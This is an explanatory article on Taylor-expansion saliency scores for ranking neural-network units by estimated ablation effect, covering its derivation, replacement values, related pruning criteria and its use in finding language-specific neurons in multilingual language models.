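# Taylor-expansion saliency for ranking neurons and finding language-specific neurons

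## What is being measured when a neuron is ranked by ablation?

Taylor-expansion saliency estimates how much each unit of a trained neural network contributes to its performance. It comes from work on image classifiers, where *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) used it to choose which parts of a network to delete so that the rest would run on small devices. Language-model researchers have since used the same calculation to look for neurons that contribute to one language rather than another. In both uses, the score is a faster substitute for ablation, in which researchers switch a neuron off, run the network again, and record how much worse or better it performs.

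### Neurons, loss and gradients

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It runs in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer using adjustable constants called parameters or weights. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to that sum. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation, written h. One common function, the ReLU, returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged, so a ReLU neuron is active on some inputs and outputs zero on others. Image networks usually apply a small filter at every position of the picture, and the resulting grid of values, called a feature map, counts as one neuron.

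The loss, L, is a single number that measures how badly the network did. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss through many small adjustments to the weights. The direction of each adjustment comes from a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as some quantity changes. Backpropagation computes gradients by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input. One backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and every activation. The derivative with respect to a neuron's activation, written g, describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in that neuron's output, h. Ablation changes h all the way to zero, and the Taylor score, the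 absolute value of g times h, uses the response to a tiny change to estimate how much the loss would change under ablation.

### Where the neurons sit in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as keeping a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to this stream, and these additions are called residual connections. The attention block mixes in information from other tokens, but in a decoder-only model it uses only the current and earlier ones. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, which gives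 the neuron activations. Each activation n scales a fixed output vector w belonging to that neuron, and the block adds the sum of n × w over all its neurons to the stream. Normalisation layers, which in modern models come just before each block, rescale the stream to a standard size.

Researchers single out feed-forward neurons because a non-linear function acts on each one separately. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate the internal coordinates, undo the rotation in the next layer, and get the same output, so no single coordinate would have a particular meaning. The non-linear function prevents this. That doesn't guarantee that any given neuron is meaningful, but Ferrando and colleagues say it makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own.

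Llama models have gated feed-forward blocks, in which the activation is multiplied by a second, linear quantity before it scales the output vector. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo et al., 2024) treats the value of the gate as the neuron's activation. Setting the gate to zero also sets the product to zero, so ablation has the same effect whether "activation" means the gate or the product, but the distinction matters for any other replacement value.

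### The size and the sign of the change

Exact ablation of one neuron is the difference

Δ = L(h = 0) − L(h),

with everything else in the network left to recompute. In a transformer, zeroing a feed-forward neuron takes its term n × w out of the residual stream, and every later layer then works from the altered stream. Part of the effect can run through the normalisation layers, since removing one vector changes the scale of all the others. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) isolated this route by fixing a neuron at its mean value and measuring the absolute change in loss twice, once normally and once with the final normalisation scale frozen. For one class of neurons the effect that remained with the scale frozen was, in some cases, only a small fraction of the whole. Ablation adds up all such routes and does not tell them apart.

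A positive Δ means the network did worse without the neuron, and a negative Δ means it did better. Negative values occur often enough to matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), for example, points to attention heads that consistently hurt performance on the task under study. The sign can also depend on the metric. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that ablating some neurons improved the logit difference, which measures how far the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, but lowered accuracy.

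Ranking neurons by signed change in loss puts harmful ones at the bottom, below the irrelevant ones, while ranking by absolute change puts them near the top. Molchanov and colleagues tried both on VGG-16, an image network they had tuned to recognise 200 bird species. They removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn, recorded the loss, and then pruned the network in ranked order without retraining. Deleting the maps with the smallest absolute change kept accuracy higher than deleting those with the lowest signed change. Their explanation is that removing maps that looked harmful individually still caused large disturbances, which accumulated. This is a good argument for using the absolute value in pruning, but it applies poorly to finding language-specific neurons. If removing a neuron improves the model's French, then French hardly depends on it, yet an absolute ranking may well list it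 among the French neurons.

Anyone who reports a neuron's "importance" also has to choose whether to average the change in loss or its absolute value. If zeroing a neuron raises the loss by 0.2 on half the examples and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 0.2.

One-at-a-time ablation measures a neuron's contribution with all the others intact, and the others can sometimes compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components replaced about 70 per cent of a disabled component's contribution, which made that component look less important than it was. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which masking a set of four neurons in a language model raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by five to six orders of magnitude. Masking three or fewer of them did only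 mild damage, so ranking single neurons by Δ would not have revealed their joint effect.

### Why zero?

Zero is not generally a neutral value for a neuron, although it is the obvious choice for switching one off and ReLU neurons often take it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model", and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeroing usually puts a network in a state that never occurred in training. The common alternatives are to use the neuron's mean over some set of inputs or its value on a different input. Researchers call the second method resampling.

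Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the problem with a poorly chosen replacement. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried about the current input, and ablation is meant to measure the effect of that deletion. But the replacement can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or end up in an incoherent state. Li and Janson call this spoofing. To limit it, they searched for the constant that does the least damage, and compared the results on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". As a reference they used counterfactual replacement, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names.

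| Replacement | Value written in | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement | Loss increase under the best constant, as a share of the increase under this method (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | average over the task's inputs | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | value on another random input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | the constant with the lowest loss | 0.907 | 100% |

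For the median component, then, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing was avoidable, and by Li and Janson's argument that part is spoofing. But they tested attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Zeroing one neuron out of thousands is a much smaller disturbance, so these figures probably overstate the problem for single neurons.

The replacement value can matter a great deal when many components are ablated at once. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small circuit of a model and replaced everything else. The original prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values. Zeroing made the circuit look better than it was, because it also removed components that normally make the right answer less likely.

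The effect of replacing a neuron's activation with a mean depends on which texts the mean is taken over. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resampled values delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 2.0 on French text and 0.1 on everything else. Replacing it with the French mean changes nothing, while replacing it with the mean over other languages removes exactly the French signal. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses the mean over the other languages. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a narrower version of the same idea, running "The Colosseum is in" with activations copied from its Italian equivalent, which varies the language and holds the fact constant.

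### The price of an exact answer

Exact ablation needs a separate forward pass for every neuron on every batch of examples, whatever the replacement value. For VGG-16, that means 4,224 passes per batch, which is slow but possible. Finding the best set of feature maps to delete would require trying up to 2^4224 combinations. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward neurons each, or 352,256 in total. At ten passes a second, one batch would take almost ten hours and one batch in each of seven languages would take nearly three days, and a stable average needs many batches.

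The count grows again if each neuron is scored separately at each token, since a neuron has its own activation at every position in the text. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion of these neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from Google DeepMind. At the same ten passes a second, ablating them one at a time would take more than eight years. Backpropagation computes g for all of them in one backward pass, which is why a score made from g and h is attractive.

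### What "language-specific" can mean

A multilingual network handles several languages with one set of parameters. One reason to use one is that a single network can replace the 90 one-way systems needed to translate between every pair of ten languages. Sharing parameters also lets a language with little text benefit from what the network learned from other languages. LLaMA-2, for instance, was trained mostly on English but can still answer in other languages. However, languages in one network can also interfere with each other, and *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) measures both helpful and harmful transfer.

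People look for language-specific neurons partly to learn how a multilingual model divides its work between what all languages share and what only one needs, and partly to control which language the model uses. Tang and colleagues hoped that switching selected neurons on or off would stop LLaMA-2 from answering Chinese questions in English. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) adds to or multiplies the activations of such neurons to steer the model's choice of language.

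The phrase "language-specific neuron" covers three claims that papers often conflate. Calling a neuron specific to French may mean that it fires more on French text than on other text, that ablating it raises the loss on French, or that ablating it does not raise the loss on other languages.

Firing is the easiest to observe because it requires no intervention. Tang and colleagues count how often a neuron's activation exceeds zero in each language, and their method, LAPE, labels neurons by how unevenly they fire across languages. But a neuron can fire on nearly every French token and write a vector that later layers hardly use, and a neuron that fires equally often in every language may be needed only for French. Only an intervention can show whether the loss depends on a neuron, and the interventions in this literature nearly always silence hundreds or thousands of neurons together, so they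 measure the effect of the group rather than of each neuron.

When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE had assigned to each language in LLaMA-2, perplexity rose mainly in that language. But it also rose in some related languages, in Spanish when they zeroed French neurons and in Japanese when they zeroed Chinese neurons.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) reports a very different result from multiple-choice tests on LLaMA2-7B. Masking LAPE's English neurons moved the English score from 0.4579 to 0.4576, whereas masking the same number of random neurons lowered it to 0.4249. The two studies used different measures, and a model's loss can rise without changing which of four options it picks, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, they show that uneven firing is weak evidence of dependence.

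Le and Li then selected neurons by their estimated contribution to the output. Masking their Vietnamese set cut the Vietnamese score from 0.3722 to 0.2233. It also cut the English score to 0.3517, almost as low as masking their English set did (0.3483), so both languages depended on those neurons. The comparison is rough because guessing among four options scores 0.25, which left the Vietnamese score little room to fall.

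If a neuron counted as Chinese only when disabling it left every other language unharmed, Llama-3.1-8B would seem to have almost no Chinese neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that disabling the neurons it had assigned to Chinese alone raised the Chinese loss by only 0.01, whereas disabling 232 neurons it had assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the Chinese loss by 1.24 and the Japanese loss by 0.92.

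## How does one backward pass estimate the effect of zeroing every neuron?

The Taylor score estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron without the new run that exact ablation needs. It takes the slope of the loss at the neuron's actual activation and extrapolates in a straight line to an activation of zero.

### The derivation

Consider the loss on one input as a function of a single neuron's activation. Earlier layers and the other neurons in the same layer keep their values, and later layers recompute. By Taylor's theorem, moving the activation from h to h + d gives

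L(h + d) = L(h) + g·d + ½·L″(ξ)·d²,

where L″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes, and ξ is some value between h and h + d. Zeroing the neuron means d = −h. Putting that in and subtracting L(h) from both sides gives

Δ = L(0) − L(h) = −g·h + ½·L″(ξ)·h².

Dropping the last term, the remainder, gives Δ ≈ −g·h. The Taylor score is the absolute value of this estimate, |g·h|. The minus sign makes sense because when g is negative, a higher activation lowers the loss, so zeroing a positive activation raises it.

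Molchanov and colleagues describe their polynomial as an expansion near h = 0, but their formula uses the gradient at the observed activation. This makes the method fast, because a single backward pass gives these gradients for every neuron. Computing the gradient at zero would require a separate forward pass for each neuron, with that neuron turned off.

They drop the remainder mainly because calculating it takes a lot of computation, and add that ReLU tends to keep it small. *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2021) applied the derivation to transformers and relied on the ReLU argument alone. That argument is only partly right. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its outputs change linearly with h as long as no ReLU switches on or off. But the loss is a curved function of those outputs, and in a transformer the attention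 and normalisation layers add more curvature.

The estimate is exact in the common case where a ReLU neuron outputs zero on an input, because both the true change and g·h are then zero. Low scores often come from activations that are close to zero. Molchanov and colleagues found that, among the lowest-scoring tenth of VGG-16's feature maps, the score followed the activation much more closely than the gradient, so the maps that would be deleted first tended to have weak activations.

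Unlike either factor alone, the product g·h is also unaffected by how a neuron is scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's activations and halving the weights that multiply them in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged. Doubling h halves g, so g·h stays the same, but a ranking by average activation would move the neuron up. Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to ranking by activation or weight size in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, and both rankings did poorly when they pruned a network that predicts where people look in a picture. The same cancellation means that in a gated feed-forward block, g·h has the same value whether h stands for the gate or for the gate times its linear partner.

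### A network with two neurons

Suppose two activations, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5, feed a single output z = h₁ − 2·h₂ = 1. The network gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z) = 0.731, so the loss is log(1 + e^−z) = 0.313. The slope of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − 0.731) = −0.269. Since z rises by 1 per unit of h₁ and falls by 2 per unit of h₂, the chain rule gives gradients of −0.269 for h₁ and 0.538 for h₂.

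| Neuron | h | g | Estimated change, −g·h | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.269 | +0.538 | +1.000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.538 | −0.269 | −0.186 |

Removing neuron 1 takes z to −1 and the loss to 1.313. Removing neuron 2 takes z to 2 and the loss to 0.127. The estimates have the right signs and correctly rank neuron 1 as more important, but the estimate for neuron 1 is little more than half the true change, and the estimate for neuron 2 is 44 per cent too large. These errors arise because the estimates assume a constant slope, while the loss gets steeper as z falls and flatter as z rises.

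Ranking neurons by the size of their estimates doesn't always give the same order as ranking them by the size of their exact effects. Suppose neuron 2 subtracted 2.2 from z instead of 1, and a constant kept z at 1. Its estimate would be −0.592, larger in size than neuron 1's +0.538, but its exact effect would be only −0.273, compared with neuron 1's +1.000.

Each score estimates the effect of removing one neuron while all the others stay. Removing both neurons of the original pair takes z to 0 and raises the loss by 0.380, but the exact increases from removing each one alone add up to 0.814, and the two estimates add up to 0.269. The first-order estimate for removing several neurons is always the sum of their individual estimates, because a linear approximation has no term for how one neuron's effect depends on another's. Molchanov and colleagues acknowledge that parameters depend on each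 other but argue that every gradient step in training already treats them as independent. That defence is fairly weak, since a gradient step moves each parameter only slightly, while ablation moves an activation to zero. Their procedure is more cautious than their argument, because they delete one feature map, train the network a little, and rescore everything before deleting the next.

### The procedure

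1. Choose a set of texts and a loss, such as the negative log-probability of each next token.
2. Run the network forward on a batch and store h for every neuron at every token.
3. Compute the loss and run backpropagation once, keeping the gradient g for each stored h. The weights stay as they are.
4. Multiply each g by its h.
5. Reduce the products to one number per neuron by averaging over tokens and examples, with the absolute value taken at some chosen stage.
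6. Average over more batches, rescale the scores within each layer if the ranking is to cover several layers, and sort.

In a transformer, a neuron's activation at one token affects the prediction at that token and, through attention, the predictions at later tokens. The gradient in step 3 includes all these effects if the loss covers the whole text.

A backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes, so scoring all 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama-2-7B on one batch takes about as long as three forward passes. Zeroing the neurons one at a time would take more than 352,000. *FuxiTranyu* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, gives this reduction in computation as its reason for using the expansion. The backward pass does require extra memory, because every activation must be stored until its gradient is computed.

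### Where the absolute value goes

Step 5 again requires choosing between averaging the changes and averaging their absolute values, which can reverse a ranking. A neuron whose product g·h is +0.4 on half the tokens and −0.4 on the other half scores 0.4 if we take absolute values before averaging, and 0 if we average first. The score of 0.4 estimates how much zeroing the neuron at a single token changes the loss, in either direction, while the score of 0 estimates how much zeroing it at every token changes the average loss.

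When each text has several tokens, a middle option is to average within each text, take the absolute value, and then average over texts. Here are three invented neurons on two sentences of two tokens each.

| Neuron | g·h in sentence 1 | g·h in sentence 2 | Absolute value per token | Absolute value per sentence | Absolute value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4, −0.4 | +0.4, −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
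| B | +0.4, +0.4 | −0.4, −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | +0.1, +0.1 | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neuron C comes last under the first rule, second under the middle one and first under the third.

Molchanov and colleagues use the middle rule, with positions in a feature map instead of tokens. They average g·h over the map, take the absolute value, and average the result over images. This fits their pruning method, because deleting a map zeroes all its positions at once, and the signed first-order effects add up. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, cite them for the criterion but take the absolute value at each position, before averaging. Xie and colleagues take the absolute value once per training example and average over the examples of a language pair. Their formula doesn't specify how to combine the tokens within a sentence. So two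 papers can both use the Taylor criterion and still score a neuron like A differently.

The choice also affects what the score can be compared with. Molchanov and colleagues define their exact ranking by the absolute change in the loss over the whole dataset (the last column of the table), but their score corresponds to the column before it. A neuron that helps on some images and hurts equally on others will get a high Taylor score and an exact value near zero, even if each individual estimate is perfect.

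The signed average over French text is the right measure for a claim such as "the model needs this neuron for French". If absolute values are taken per token or per sentence before averaging, a neuron that is active in French but only sometimes helps is also counted as important for French.

### Comparing neurons in different layers

Molchanov and colleagues found that raw scores came out on different scales in different layers, so that a single ranking across the network mixed unlike quantities. Their remedy, layer-wise ℓ2 normalisation, divides each score s by the root of the summed squares of all n scores in its layer:

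normalised score = sᵢ / √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

If one layer has the scores 3 and 4 and another has 0.03 and 0.04, both layers end up with 0.6 and 0.8. The order of neurons within a layer stays the same, and only the comparison between layers changes.

In image networks, part of the mismatch comes from averaging over the feature map. On a 224 × 224 image, a map has 50,176 positions in the first layer of VGG-16 and 196 in the last convolutional layer. Deleting a map removes the sum over its positions, so using the mean understates the effect of deleting the earliest maps by a factor of 256 relative to the last ones. Dividing by the layer's total cancels that factor. In a language model, every layer processes the same tokens, so this reason for normalising does not apply.

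A drawback of normalisation is that it assumes all layers matter equally, giving each the same total importance. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, criticised the rule for this assumption and reported that it fails in networks with skip connections. This is probably because a skip connection lets information bypass a layer, so some layers contribute very little, and rescaling hides this. A transformer's residual connections are skip connections. Theis and colleagues, however, found that the normalised and unnormalised versions did about equally well at pruning their gaze network.

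Normalising each language's scores separately can also change which language a neuron appears to favour. Suppose a neuron scores 0.2 on French and 0.1 on German, and the square root of the summed squared scores in its layer is 4 for French and 1 for German. Dividing by these values gives 0.05 for French and 0.10 for German, so the neuron now appears to favour German. This is probably a correction if French scores are higher throughout the layer simply because the French texts were harder to predict, but it could be an error if they are higher for another reason.

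### Relevance as the slope of a gate

The product g·h is older than modern image networks. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for a way to trim small networks down to the units that mattered. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, which is exact ablation, and noted that computing it takes a full pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid this they imagined a gate on each unit, a coefficient α that multiplies its output. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it is gone. They then approximated the difference between these two errors by the slope at α = 1:

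relevance = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α.

The later layers receive α·h, so by the chain rule ∂E/∂α equals g·h when α is 1. Relevance is therefore −g·h, the signed version of the Taylor score. Computing it doesn't require adding the gate to the network, because α stays at 1.

Mozer and Smolensky kept the sign, and smoothed the slope with a running average because it fluctuated strongly during training. One of their tests used four inputs. Only the first was needed for a perfect answer, but the second and third were also correlated with the answer. The connection weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first input and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the rest. The estimates correctly identified the first input as the relevant one, but its exact relevance was 5.36, more than ten times the estimate.

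They also found that the choice of loss can reverse the ranking. They trained a network with two hidden units to switch its output on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and the other learned the exception, when all inputs are off. Their average relevances were 1.49 and 0.17 with the absolute error, but 0.029 and 0.033 with the squared error, the usual choice for training, so the exception unit ranked first. The slope of the squared error shrinks towards zero as an output approaches its target, and since the network always learned the exception last, that one case accounted for most of the remaining slope.

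The log-probability loss of a language model has a milder form of the same problem. In the two-neuron example, the slope with respect to z was one minus the probability of the right answer. When that probability is 0.99, the slope is only 0.01, so tokens the model already predicts well add almost nothing to any neuron's score. A Taylor ranking therefore mostly reflects the hard tokens, and a language the model predicts poorly tends to produce larger scores for neurons in general.

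Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) arrived at the same product in *PerforatedCNNs* while making image networks faster. They skipped the calculation at some positions in the picture and copied the nearest computed value instead. To choose the positions, they estimated the "impact" of replacing a single value with zero as |g·h|, summed it over all feature maps at that position, and averaged over the training images. The averages were higher near the centre because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle. An averaged score therefore depends on the examples as well as the network, so a neuron's score for a language also depends on the texts chosen to represent that language. Skipping positions in one layer also changed the impacts in all the others, and recalculating them along the way gave better results.

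### Optimal Brain Damage and the missing first-order term

A year after Mozer and Smolensky, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, started from the same expansion and threw away the part that the Taylor score keeps. They wanted to delete single weights u from a network that read handwritten digits. If each weight uᵢ changes by dᵢ, the error changes by

Σ gᵢ·dᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ·dᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ·dᵢ·dⱼ (over pairs with i ≠ j) + higher-order terms,

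where gᵢ is here the gradient of the average error with respect to a weight, and Hᵢⱼ is its second derivative with respect to two weights. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where every gᵢ is zero, and dropped the first sum. They dropped the pair terms as well, since their network of about 2,600 weights already had 6.5 million second derivatives, and then the higher-order terms. With d = −u, each weight keeps a saliency of

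½·Hᵢᵢ·uᵢ².

A procedure much like backpropagation computes all the Hᵢᵢ with about as much computation as a gradient requires. At a minimum of the loss, none of them is negative, so no deletion is predicted to lower the loss.

Dropping the pair terms means assuming that deletions don't interact. Le Cun and colleagues checked this by comparing the total saliency of the deleted weights with the actual rise in error. The two agreed until about 800 weights, or 30 per cent, had been deleted, then diverged, partly because the pair terms had become important. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

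The first-order term is substantial on a single example. In the two-neuron network, the second-order terms are +0.393 for neuron 1 and +0.098 for neuron 2. Adding them to the first-order estimates gives +0.931 and −0.171, close to the exact +1.000 and −0.186. The second-order terms alone would predict harm from removing either neuron, but removing neuron 2 actually helps.

The argument for dropping the first-order term concerns its average over the training data, and it applies to neurons as well as weights. A feed-forward neuron in a transformer adds h × w to the residual stream, where h is its activation and w is its output vector. The dot product of w with the gradient of the loss with respect to w equals g·h summed over all tokens, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to w averages to zero over the training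 data, so g·h does too. A score that takes the absolute value after averaging would therefore be close to zero for every neuron.

Molchanov and colleagues accept that the mean of g·h vanishes, and reply that its spread does not. If the products follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean of their absolute values is

σ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.8·σ.

The paper calls this proportional to the variance, but the formula gives the standard deviation. It also assumes only that the samples are independent and identically distributed, while the factor 0.8 requires a normal distribution. The central point holds even if the distribution isn't normal. In a well-trained network, the Taylor score measures how strongly a neuron raises or lowers the loss from one example to the next, and gives almost no information about the net direction.

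In a multilingual model, the average of g·h must be zero over the whole training mixture, but it need not be zero within each language. Suppose French is a tenth of the training data and removing some neuron would, to first order, raise the French loss by 0.02. The estimates for the other languages must then average about −0.002 to bring the total to zero. A signed average for each language can therefore carry information about which languages a neuron serves, and taking absolute values before averaging discards it. The balance is only approximate in large language models, because their training stops well short of an exact minimum.

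### Squares, curvature and Fisher information

In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues replaced the absolute value with a square. They defined a parameter's importance as the squared change in loss when it is set to zero, and estimated this as (g·w)², where w is the parameter and g is its gradient. For a whole neuron, they placed a gate after it, fixed at 1 as in *Skeletonization*, and squared the slope of the loss with respect to the gate. Squaring doesn't change the ranking on a single example, but it can once scores are averaged across examples.

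If the gate slope averages zero, its mean square is its variance. If the loss is also a negative log-probability, this variance estimates an entry of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predicted probabilities change when a parameter changes.

Theis and colleagues had reached the squared gate slope a year earlier from the second-order side. Like Le Cun and colleagues they dropped the first-order term, and they reported that keeping it made their pruning worse. They then used an identity for the average curvature. For a log-probability loss, the second derivative equals the mean squared first derivative minus a correction, and the correction vanishes when the model's probabilities match the true ones. In gate form, where r is the value of g·h summed over all the positions of a feature map on one image, the predicted rise in average loss is

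½ × the mean of r² over images.

In the two-neuron network, for example, the curvature of the loss with respect to z is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. The squared slope is 0.269² = 0.072 when the expected answer is right, and 0.731² = 0.534 when the other answer is right. If the two answers occur as often as the model predicts, the squared slopes average 0.731 × 0.072 + 0.269 × 0.534 = 0.197, the same as the curvature, although the squared slope on any single example can differ a lot from the curvature.

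A model's probabilities never match the true ones exactly, so Theis and colleagues gave a second derivation, which measures the effect of pruning as the distance between the predictions of the pruned and unpruned models. Both this distance and its slope are zero when all gates are at 1, so the second-order term is the leading one, without any assumption about convergence. The distance's curvature is again the Fisher information. To compute it, they still used the observed answers instead of answers drawn from the model, so the estimate still depends somewhat on the model's accuracy.

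In a well-trained network, the second-order term that Le Cun and colleagues kept and the spread that Molchanov and colleagues measured are thus closely related. Under the normal distribution assumed above, a mean absolute score of s per example corresponds to a rise in average loss of about 0.79·s². Removing a neuron with a score of 0.1 should therefore raise the average loss by about 0.008, not 0.1.

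Averaging also causes a problem when the calculation uses weight gradients, as the 2019 method often does. Backpropagation returns weight gradients already combined over the batch, so positive and negative values from different examples cancel before they can be squared. Molchanov and colleagues found that summing g·w over a large group of weights and then squaring gave a score with very little relation to the true importance, which they attributed to average gradients tending to zero. Activation gradients avoid the problem because each example in the batch has its own.

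Squared and absolute scores did about equally well in the pruning tests of Theis and colleagues, but they can differ sharply when used to find language-specific neurons. Suppose one neuron's g·h is always +0.4 or −0.4, while another's is 0 on 99 per cent of tokens and +4 or −4 on the rest, as might happen if the second neuron fired only on one rare language in mixed text. Both have a mean square of 0.16, but their mean absolute values are 0.4 and 0.04, so ranking by absolute score over the mixed text would put the second neuron far below the first.

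## How well did the estimate match exact ablation in image networks?

Two sets of experiments, from 2016 and 2019, compared the Taylor score with exact ablation in networks that classify photographs. In both, the researchers switched off one feature map at a time, ranked the maps by how much the loss changed, and checked how closely the Taylor ranking matched this exact ranking. These experiments made up much of the evidence available when Xie and colleagues applied the score to translation models in 2021.

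They measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items and gives 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For N items it is

1 − 6·Σd² / (N·(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's places in the two orderings.

### VGG-16 and AlexNet

In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues tested VGG-16 and the older, smaller AlexNet. They tuned both on photographs of 200 bird species and, separately, of 102 flower species. They also tested AlexNet on ImageNet, the large general collection of photographs on which it was first trained. They compared the Taylor score with a map's mean activation, the size of its weights, and Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), Le Cun and colleagues' second-order method.

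In the table, "within" is the correlation computed in each layer and then averaged over layers, and "across" is the correlation over a single ranking of all the maps in the network. The normalised column uses the layer-wise ℓ2 rule.

| Network and photographs | Taylor, within | Mean activation, within | OBD, within | Weight size, within | Taylor, across, raw | Taylor, across, normalised | OBD, across, raw |
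|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

On the bird and flower datasets, the Taylor score matched exact ablation best, both within layers and, after normalisation, across them. Without normalisation, it was nearly useless for comparing feature maps in different layers of VGG-16. In the bird network, its correlation with exact ablation was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last. Adding mean activation to the score barely improved the match.

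The ImageNet result is much weaker. Within layers, the Taylor score did no better than OBD and hardly better than weight size, which can be computed without data. Across layers, the normalised Taylor score reached only 0.55, compared with 0.72 for OBD and 0.67 for raw weight size. The ImageNet network is arguably the most similar of the five to a large language model, because it was still doing the broad task it was first trained on, whereas the other four had each been adapted to a small, specialised dataset.

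The bird experiment was also unusual because the researchers measured the exact effects on the training photographs. VGG-16's loss on these was only 0.0046, equivalent to giving the right species a probability of about 99.5 per cent. Removing a map could raise that loss a great deal but could lower it by 0.0046 at most, so harmful maps had little influence on the ranking. A language model's loss is far higher, so ablation could lower it by much more.

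### Gates in networks with skip connections

By 2019 most image networks had skip connections and batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature map's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the map's standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues placed the gate for their squared score after this layer. They compared this gate score with their 2016 score on three networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-101 has skip connections, DenseNet-201 passes each layer's maps on to many later layers, and VGG11-BN has no such shortcuts.

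| Network | Gate score, within | Gate score, across | 2016 score, within | 2016 score, across | Weight size, within | Weight size, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.586 | 0.287 | 0.651 | 0.587 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.699 | 0.472 | 0.737 | 0.300 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.581 | 0.968 | 0.603 | 0.812 |

The paper also gives Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. For ResNet-101, its values imply that the gate score ordered about 92 per cent of all pairs of maps correctly and the 2016 score about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within layers, the 2016 score did slightly worse than weight size on all three networks, although it had done much better than weight size on the birds and flowers.

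On VGG11-BN, the 2016 score reached a correlation of 0.968 across layers but only 0.581 within them. This can happen when layers differ so much in importance that ranking the layers correctly is enough to order most pairs of feature maps correctly. A score can therefore correlate well across layers and still rank the feature maps within each layer poorly.

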